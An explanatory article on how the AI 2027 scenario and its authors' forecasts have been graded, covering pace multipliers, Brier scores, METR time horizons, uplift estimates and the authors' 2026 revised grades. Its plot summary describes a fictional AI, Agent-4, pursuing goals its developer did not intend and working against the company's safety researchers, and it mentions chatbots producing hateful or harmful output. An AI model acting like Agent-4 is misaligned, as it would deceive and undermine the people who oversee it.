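# Published scorecards grading AI 2027 and similar AI forecasts

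## What AI 2027 predicted and how such claims can be graded

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake human ability by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it on 3 April 2025. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the other four authors' draft in livelier prose. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. This time the authors named "predictive accuracy" as their goal and included many dates and numbers so that people could check years later who had been right. Several people, including the authors, have since done so. Their results are scorecards, which are published judgements of a forecast's claims against what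 happened, whether or not the grading rule is stated.

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, which look good in demonstrations but do real work badly. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the largest datacentres in the world and trains Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026 China's leadership centralizes the country's AI research around one company, and late that year a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. In March Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4, in September, surpasses every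 human at AI research, but its goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. After the company's safety researchers find signs that it is working against them, the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and another in which it races on and by December 2027 has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027's claims about 2025 and 2026 come in different forms, some easier to check than others. Some are dated numbers. In a footnote, AI 2027 forecast that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which measures the percentage of real software bugs a model fixes. A grader still has to decide, for example, when "mid-2025" ends and whether a model may try each bug several times and submit its best attempt. Other claims are descriptions. AI 2027 calls the agents of mid-2025 "impressive in theory (and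 in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and no measurement settles how unreliable an agent must be for that to count as true. Such a description can also hold up because it was already true on publication day. A third group of claims concerns political events. In the story's mid-2026, China begins to nationalise AI research and sends over 80% of its new AI chips to a single protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Outsiders would probably notice nationalisation on that scale but not the share of chips, so a grader has to decide how much credit to give for partial fulfilment.

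The authors were more confident about 2025 and 2026 than about later years. For those two years they mostly extended straight lines on computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the story, AI speeds up AI research from 2027 on, and they thought this later progress might plausibly run about five times slower or faster than they described. On the *About Us* page they name April 2027 as the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

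### The most likely year and the median year

On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the site because readers could easily take the title to mean that they expected all this in 2027. They explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median year is the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened.

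The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027.

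*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives actual forecasts of when an AI would be able to do all of a leading company's coding. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic, who did not co-write the story, had a median of 2028, and a group of three professional forecasters had 2033. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when the team began drafting and had slipped to 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admitted that the team kept 2027 in the story partly "because it would be annoying to change", and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile-fast scenario.

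A grader must therefore choose between scoring the story and scoring the authors' probabilities, and the choice can reverse the verdict. If 2027 ends without an AI that can do all the coding, the story will have been wrong about its central event, but Lifland's median of 2030 will still look reasonable. The authors also call their scenario unusually fast, so they expect the world to lag behind it somewhat, and a modest lag is no evidence against their probabilities.

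Grading only the probabilities has drawbacks, though. The story is what most people read. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's reply to press coverage from early 2026, concedes that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently. It also objects that *The Guardian* and other papers compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the change of mind look larger than it was. An interval from 2026 to beyond 2050 is also very hard to prove wrong. The story attaches no odds to most of its events, including the Chinese merger, so many near-term claims have no probability to score. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working through specific ones is valuable even when each is unlikely.

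### The measures

Benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them. Forecasters therefore lean on the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

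$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. For example, if $k = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A forecast should therefore be compared with a measurement that uses the same reliability level.

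Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, and METR (2026) tried to correct the misreading that the AI works alone for that long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure has become very noisy at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026 the problem had grown, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,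 warned that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up work. Graders need to distinguish coding uplift, which covers only programming, from uplift for AI software research as a whole, which also covers everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. When AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress as "50% faster" in early 2026, it is using the broader measure, so one week with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) notes that a coding uplift of 2x implies much less than 2x for the research as a whole, because experiments compete for scarce chips.

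It also matters what a speed-up is measured against. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because this result measures the gain over an earlier AI, it can't be used to grade a forecast of the gain over no AI.

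The scenario's main milestones are levels of automation. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's strict definition, a company has a Superhuman Coder (SC) when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The story reaches this point in March 2027. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) instead uses a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A grader who checks the story's March 2027 date against the arrival of an AC is using an easier test than the original.

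The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They now expect it in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. Companies do not have to make this choice publicly, so outside graders will mostly have to infer these milestones from indirect evidence.

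### Four ways to grade one claim

In an invented example, the best AI model scores 60% on a benchmark on 1 January, and a forecaster predicts that a later model will score 80% by 31 December. The best score on that date is 75%.

Under a hit-or-miss rule the claim failed, because 75% is less than 80%. This method needs a clear resolution, meaning the rule, and the decision under it, that settles how a question came out. If the rule doesn't specify whether a company's own reported score counts, people will argue about that instead. The method discards information, since a final score of 61% would have earned the same "miss" as 79%. A forecaster can also collect hits by predicting only what is nearly certain.

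A status label is a verdict in words, such as "confirmed", "on track", "behind" or "not yet testable". Most graders would probably call the invented claim "behind", though one impressed by a gain of 15 points in a year might choose a more favorable label. Labels suit descriptions without numbers, and they allow a verdict before the deadline. For example, a score of 70% at the end of June would have been "on track". Totals are the weak point, because a headline such as "most claims confirmed" depends on where the grader sets the boundaries between labels, how many easy claims are in the list, and whether untestable claims are counted.

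The AI Futures Project's own measure is the pace multiplier, on which 1x means that reality is keeping to the scenario's schedule and 0.5x that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form it divides the progress made by the progress predicted:

$$\frac{75 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.75$$

At a pace of 0.75x, progress the forecaster expected to take 12 months takes 16, if the pace holds. This multiplier is more informative than recording a miss, but it measures speed. The final score of 75% is about 94% of the predicted level. Pace and level are easy to confuse, and one of the scenario's authors had to explain the difference on the blog Second Thoughts.

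The multiplier also depends heavily on the starting point. If the best model had really stood at 70% on 1 January, the same final score would give 5/10, or 0.5x. For quantities that grow by doubling, the grader must also choose whether to measure progress in doublings or in the original units. If a forecaster expects a time horizon to go from one hour to four and it reaches two, the pace is 0.5x in doublings and 0.33x in hours.

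A probability score requires the forecaster to have given odds in advance. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The invented claim came out "no", so:

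- a forecaster who gave it 70% scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49;
- a forecaster who gave it 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

Forecasters score best on average by stating what they actually believe, so they have no incentive to make timid claims. But a good score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because the forecaster may just have been lucky.

Whether a forecast is written as a story or as probabilities also affects its grade. The forecaster whose modal year was 2027 gave the milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.09, while a story by the same person in which it arrives in March 2027 is simply wrong.

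## The authors' first scorecard, February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project published Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades for AI 2027's predictions about 2025. They concluded that progress on the quantitative claims was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative claims were on pace. They counted nothing after 31 December 2025, so the grades cover about nine months of a 33-month story and leave out the coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in early February.

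Lifland and Kokotajlo also wanted the grades to help them forecast. In the AI Futures Project's post, they describe four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether the world is roughly following it, and then make the forecast faster or slower to match. The pace multiplier depends on the third step, because if the world had gone in a different direction from the story, comparing their speeds wouldn't be meaningful.

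### From one claim to a multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo state no formula for the multiplier in their text, and OpenAI's valuation shows why the formula matters. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the story the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months later, but OpenAI took until October, six months after publication. Comparing elapsed times gives

$$\frac{\text{months predicted}}{\text{months taken}} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

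A grader could instead fix a date and measure how much of the predicted rise had happened by then, as in the invented benchmark example. This works badly for a private company, whose official valuation changes only when it sells shares. If OpenAI's valuation was still $300 billion at the end of June, its measured pace was zero on that day and respectable after the next share sale.

Lifland later gave the valuation's pace as 44%, and either method can produce roughly that number. If "June" means the end of June and "October" means the middle of October, the elapsed times are 2.9 and 6.4 months, a ratio of 0.45. The other method needs a predicted valuation for the end of 2025. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026, so steady percentage growth from June would put it at about $760 billion at the end of 2025. By then, OpenAI had gained $200 billion of the predicted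 $460 billion, a ratio of about 0.43.

Elapsed time is the better basis for the authors' next step, lengthening the scenario's timeline. It also avoids the choice between counting in doublings and counting in the original units, since the date is the same either way. But it requires a forecast detailed enough to show when today's level was expected, and AI 2027 often gives only starting and ending values.

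### Benchmarks, money, uplift and compute

Among the benchmarks, progress fell furthest behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this prediction against the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace.

The result depends heavily on which score is used. In the discussion of wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a commenter put the public leaderboard at about 75.2% on 1 July, which would give 0.25x. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum reader's six-month review, credited Opus 4.1 with 80%, which would give 0.62x. The higher figure probably comes from a setup that allows several attempts at each bug, so it can be fairly compared with the 72% starting point only if that came from the same kind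 of test.

The forecast was only about ten points too high, but that meant most of the 13-point rise the authors had predicted did not happen. Respondents to a separate 2025 forecasting survey also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. The research group Epoch AI called that fairly close in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Lifland has put the average pace of revenue and valuation at 80%. With valuation at 44%, that implies about 116% for revenue. One reader of the post took the strong revenue and weak benchmarks as evidence that adoption was growing faster than capability. That may be right, but revenue beat the forecast by only about a tenth, and the weak benchmark result came mostly from one test over a few months.

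Uplift for AI software research as a whole was well behind the forecast, and the meaning of its 17% grade was later disputed. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that most of the shortfall comes from lowering their estimate of uplift in early 2025, the starting point. They lowered it after METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The trial had not been published when they wrote AI 2027. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original estimate for the beginning of the year.

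Suppose a forecaster believes in April that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, and predicts 1.4 times by December. She later decides that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.2 in December. Comparing the December figure with her original April estimate shows no progress. But the speedup rose by 0.15 from the corrected April figure, against a predicted rise of 0.2, which is 0.75 times the predicted pace. The first comparison captures a real error, her overestimate of how useful AI was in April, but it is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing.

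A reader on the AI Futures Project blog was surprised by the low uplift grade, having seen more progress than expected late in the year, and pointed out that the data were thin. Nearly all of it was self-reported, and users of Claude Opus 4.6 had estimated speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%. One of the authors agreed that they badly needed better estimates and conceded that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. Uplift drives the story's acceleration in 2027, so it is unfortunate that the authors had to grade it entirely from their own estimates.

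Compute, the processing power available for AI, was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest single training run. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-0 with 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and is preparing for a run of 10²⁸. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the story begins. They called their uncertainty extremely wide because companies keep these figures secret.

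### The time horizon and the misdrawn graph

Lifland and Kokotajlo report two paces for METR's 80% time horizon, 1.04x against a trajectory from their April 2025 forecasting model and 0.66x against the curve they had published, which contained a bug.

They had meant to draw a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

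$$T_n = d\,(1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^{\,n-1}) = d\cdot\frac{1 - 0.85^{\,n}}{0.15}$$

This total never exceeds $d/0.15$, or about 6.7 times $d$, however large $n$ becomes. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite in under 27 months. The authors defend this odd-sounding result by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

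However, the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon, as the group explained in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Doubling the logarithm is a much larger step. If the horizon is measured in minutes, two such doublings take it from 4 to 16 and then to 256. The resulting curve rose too quickly in 2025, but by the start of 2027 it was about level with the model's central trajectory.

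In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous forum critic, had complained that the curve did not come from the authors' timelines model. The authors accepted this, explaining that the curve was a simplified stand-in that Lifland had run out of time to replace before publication. They found the bug themselves some months later. For the 1.04x grade, they used a central run from among those that produced a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, as in the story.

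Both comparisons are legitimate, but a grader judging what the authors told people should use 0.66x, because the public saw the misdrawn curve and Kokotajlo and Alexander cited it in 2025 when new METR results landed near it. Kokotajlo added, however, that it was far too early to call. The authors argue that the mistake understated their case, because the same results would have looked even faster against the central trajectory. They are right about the direction, but the model behind that trajectory had its own faults, and correcting them moved one version's median date for a Superhuman Coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

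The 1.04x figure is also weaker support for the story than it looks, because most of the growth on the central trajectory comes later. That trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the cutoff, at 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon must be shorter. Getting from there to 120 hours in a year takes more than four and a half doublings, while the long-run trend of one every seven months would give fewer than two. So even if progress was on schedule in December 2025, it had to become much faster to stay on schedule.

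Measurement error makes the comparison even less certain. METR's 95% interval for that Opus 4.5 figure ran from under two hours to over twenty. Even the older error bars spanned a factor of about two, or one doubling, in each direction. If a trajectory predicts three doublings over the grading period, an error of one doubling in the final measurement changes the calculated pace by a third, nearly the whole difference between 1.04x and 0.66x. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than single estimates because the errors are partly correlated.

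### How the weighting changes the grade

The headline figure also depends on how the authors average. They graded 15 predictions, seven of them about compute. Averaging within categories first and then across them gave a pace between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The authors' preferred range is close to what they would have got by leaving out the seven compute items. A mean of 0.75 over 15 items implies a total of 11.25. If the compute items averaged 1x, which is roughly what "mostly on pace" suggests, the other eight total 4.25 and average 0.53x. If compute averaged 0.9x, the others averaged 0.62x.

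The authors prefer weighting by category because most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable an AI will be for a given amount of compute, and they can track capability directly. This is a good reason. The seven compute items are also likely to rise and fall together, since one wave of datacentre construction affects several of them, and splitting a forecast into more items shouldn't give it more weight. Lifland's account of the writing process also supports this approach. He told AXRP that the team could adjust the compute numbers after drafting without changing the story much, whereas moving the takeoff by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

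But weighting the categories equally is also arbitrary. It gives uplift, which the authors can only estimate, as much weight as all seven compute predictions combined. Yet compute matters in their own forecasting. Later in the same post, they push back their projected dates because they expect compute growth to slow.

The category figure is more useful for judging how close AI is to automating its own research, and choosing it made the authors' grade worse. The median of 84% better shows how accurate the individual predictions were, since progress on at least eight of the 15 ran at 84% of the predicted pace or faster.

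### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and the end of that year is 33 months after. At 65% of the pace these become

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

Counting from April 2025, takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in July 2029, which matches the authors' "late-2027 to mid-2029". The other averages give noticeably different dates by the same rule:

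| Average used | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 0.58x | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Authors' headline figure | 0.65x | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| All 15 items, mean | 0.75x | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| All 15 items, median | 0.84x | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the projected start of takeoff by almost a year. The choice of which point in the story counts as the start of takeoff has a smaller effect. Using March 2027, when the story's Superhuman Coder arrives, instead of January delays the projected start at 65% from December 2027 to March 2028.

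The projection also assumes that the pace measured over nine months will hold for several more years, although the scenario's central claim is that everything accelerates during that period. It stretches the takeoff by the same factor, from 12 months to about 18, although nobody has observed a takeoff to compare with the scenario's. It also treats an average of revenue, benchmark scores, uplift and datacentres as though it determined when automation arrives. If uplift turned out to be the bottleneck, a strong year for revenue wouldn't bring automation closer.

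Lifland and Kokotajlo dealt with one of these problems. They expected the 2025 pace to drop as growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers slowed. They set their newer AI Futures Model to reproduce the projected dates without this slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Including AI's contribution to designing better hardware, which the model leaves out, would shorten the takeoff.

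The scorecard was one piece of evidence among others, and both authors expected later dates than it implied. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with about a year from there to superintelligence. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with about two years from there to superintelligence. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task had moved later by much more than a 65% pace would justify. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts. Lifland attributed his changes to corrections in the old model, the METR slowdown result and early output from the new model.

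### Disputed grades for the qualitative claims

Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on the descriptive claims passage by passage, without fixed labels or a count. Much of the text held up well. AI 2027 predicted that computer-using agents would be advertised as personal assistants but struggle to find widespread use. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, then struggled to get many people to use it. Coding agents started to change how programmers work, as predicted, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked themselves down slightly for predicting that workers would instruct these agents through Slack or Teams, which was not especially common.

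AI 2027 also describes how companies train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to obey a written specification of its behaviour. The authors admit that this was already true when they published and call it an easy prediction. Much the same is true of the statement that researchers could not yet read an AI's goals from its internals. These passages should carry little weight in the judgment that "most qualitative predictions are on pace".

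The clearest qualitative miss was the size of OpenBrain's lead. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real gap between the top American companies to be zero to two months. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog thought even this was too generous, because different companies led in different areas and the authors hadn't named the leader. The reader also said that the public now seemed to get the best coding models about a month after the companies did, whereas the story had suggested a long period of secret progress with Agent-1. One author agreed and apologized for leaving this out. These errors matter because much of the plot depends on one company being far ahead in secret.

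Another reader questioned how claims about Agent-1 in late 2025 could be mostly correct when the published graph appeared to require an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any 2025 model. The authors' comment on the passage partly answers this. It notes that, compared with the description of Agent-1 as "great at helping with AI research", real models were helping a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of research, which is closer to partial credit than to a confirmed prediction.

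AI 2027 also predicted that models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample and left it unresolved. A footnote in the original text, written before the incident, had restricted the claim to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke, and Grok's was only partly provoked. The prediction fails if even part of the incident qualifies, so a stricter grader would have marked it wrong.

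The grade for bioweapons drew the most detailed objection. AI 2027 had said that Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists design such weapons. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this on track because OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating to "High" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. A reader replied that both steps were precautionary. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level, and OpenAI had said that it expected upcoming models to reach "High". The reader added that the underlying studies mostly tested whether AI helps novices, and that there was much less evidence that it gets them through laboratory work or helps experts past the hardest steps. The objection is convincing, because the companies' decisions show that they took the risk seriously, not that the predicted capability had arrived.

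### What to check at the end of 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo named the measures they would watch next, with the values that correspond to AI 2027's schedule:

- **Research uplift:** AI makes AI software research as a whole 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.
- **Revenue and valuation:** the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and is worth $2.5 trillion.
- **Time horizon:** the 80% coding horizon reaches about three working weeks on the April 2025 model's central trajectory, or about a year on a trajectory the authors drew by hand for their newer model.
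- **Other benchmarks:** they had registered no AI 2027 predictions for these, since the tests did not exist when they wrote the story.

Some of these will be hard to settle. Most uplift studies cover only coding, including the Anthropic staff survey that had already produced a median of 2x. Lifland later gave the story's valuation for December 2026 as $3 trillion, $500 billion more than the figure in the post.

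The two time horizons are much further apart. A reader asked whether the actual prediction was 120 hours or a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, about four doublings above 120, so an AI exactly on schedule by the first standard would be far behind by the second. The 120-hour figure is the fairer test of AI 2027 because it comes from the forecasting model the authors published alongside the story. The one-year figure comes from one they built eight months later.

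They also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027, which puzzled the same reader. The guess follows from their arithmetic, because at 65% of the scenario's pace takeoff would begin in December 2027. Progress could therefore be well behind the scenario and takeoff could still begin that year.

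## The authors' revised grades, August and November 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The three authors made these changes mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. They still used February's pace of 65%, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028.

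On 16 August, Lifland and the same two colleagues published a new grade and new forecasts. They estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace, depending on which metrics they chose and how they averaged them. When they needed a single number, they used 75%.

### How much of the rise came from new data

The authors graded a different list of predictions this time:

- They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, as too old.
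- They estimated uplift for AI software research separately for public and internal models. In February they had compared one estimate with both of the scenario's figures.
- They did not grade the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data on its current value.

A rough reconstruction from February's numbers gives an idea of how much the new list could matter. In February, revenue and valuation averaged 80% of the predicted pace and uplift 17%. Suppose that compute was exactly on pace, and that the benchmark category contained only SWE-bench Verified at 0.19x and the time horizon at 1.04x, which average about 0.62x. The four categories then average

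$$\frac{0.62 + 0.80 + 0.17 + 1.00}{4} \approx 0.65$$

which is the February headline. Without SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark category rises to 1.04x and the average becomes

$$\frac{1.04 + 0.80 + 0.17 + 1.00}{4} \approx 0.75$$

So dropping one failed prediction could account for the whole rise from 65% to 75% without any new data. This probably overstates the effect, since any other benchmark in the category would dilute it and actual progress had also continued. Time horizons kept growing quickly in early 2026, and one author has said that leading companies' revenue overtook the scenario's figure after the February post.

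Comparing the ranges is safer than comparing the headline figures. February's four averages ran from 58% to 84%, and August's estimates from 70% to 90%, so the bottom rose by 12 points and the top by six. February's average across individual predictions was already 75%. Some real acceleration is likely, but probably less than ten points.

Dropping old predictions makes sense for someone who wants to know how fast AI is moving now, because a benchmark target for mid-2025 has little to do with progress in 2026. But a record of how well the authors forecast should keep their misses. The dropped predictions weren't all misses, since most of February's compute predictions had been on pace.

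Uplift remained far behind the other metrics, partly because of the lowered starting estimate that had also affected it in February. The AI Futures Project conceded that this made "pace" an unnatural way to describe uplift.

### What the grade did to the forecasts

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the authors calculated, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates fit a story in which it arrives about 20 months after publication, around December 2026:

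$$\frac{20}{0.75} \approx 27 \text{ months} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20}{0.60} \approx 33 \text{ months}$$

The grade had little direct influence on the forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of it, to a median of November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three now forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier posts had been unclear about this, so comparisons with their older medians are slightly imprecise.

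Most of the August forecasting relied on coding uplift instead. Lifland and colleagues preferred it to time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In their simplest version, the part of uplift above 1x doubles every $d$ months. If uplift is $U_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $U_{AC}$, the wait is

$$t = d \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

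Kokotajlo's medians were 2x today, 20x for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. That gives about 21 months, or May 2028.

The Automated Coder's forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody had measured well. A METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x, probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees had reported about 4x in April. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2x gives a date of May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027. The authors were encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates, but they admitted that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that fit what they already believed.

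### The verdicts on China, security and public attention

The authors called public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI, their "biggest predictive error". The survey they had picked to measure it showed no progress. They suspected they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters can blame the measure for almost any miss, and the authors were right to keep this one on the list as an error.

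The authors judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", to be more of a miss. They reasoned that outsiders would probably have heard by August if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. The authors, who say they aren't China experts, still expected that there had been some awakening there, as elsewhere, which falls far short of the nationalisation in the story.

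Security was another miss. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has reached SL3, a level of protection that should keep out cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The definition covers only human attackers, so it is unclear how to count AI agents. The authors thought that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be rated SL3 because they were not secure against the AI agents of the time. They acknowledged that a grader who considered only the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, might rate the companies' security more favorably.

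They accepted the claim that China's best models would be about six months behind OpenBrain's. They measured the gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Another version of the same post gives the gap as about four months, with the same verdict of "basically right". Both numbers are close enough to six, but the difference between them shows that these are loose judgements. They also thought the story's figure of 12% for China's share of compute still seemed reasonable, but "not yet testable" would have been a better label, since they said they didn't have a great sense of how much compute China had.

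### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The next update came less than three months later. The authors wrote it in a hurry because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

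The evaluators' main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounded this to about twice the historical rate and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which success is easy to check, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

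METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues combined the two numbers into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. The result fits a calculation in which AI contributes 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

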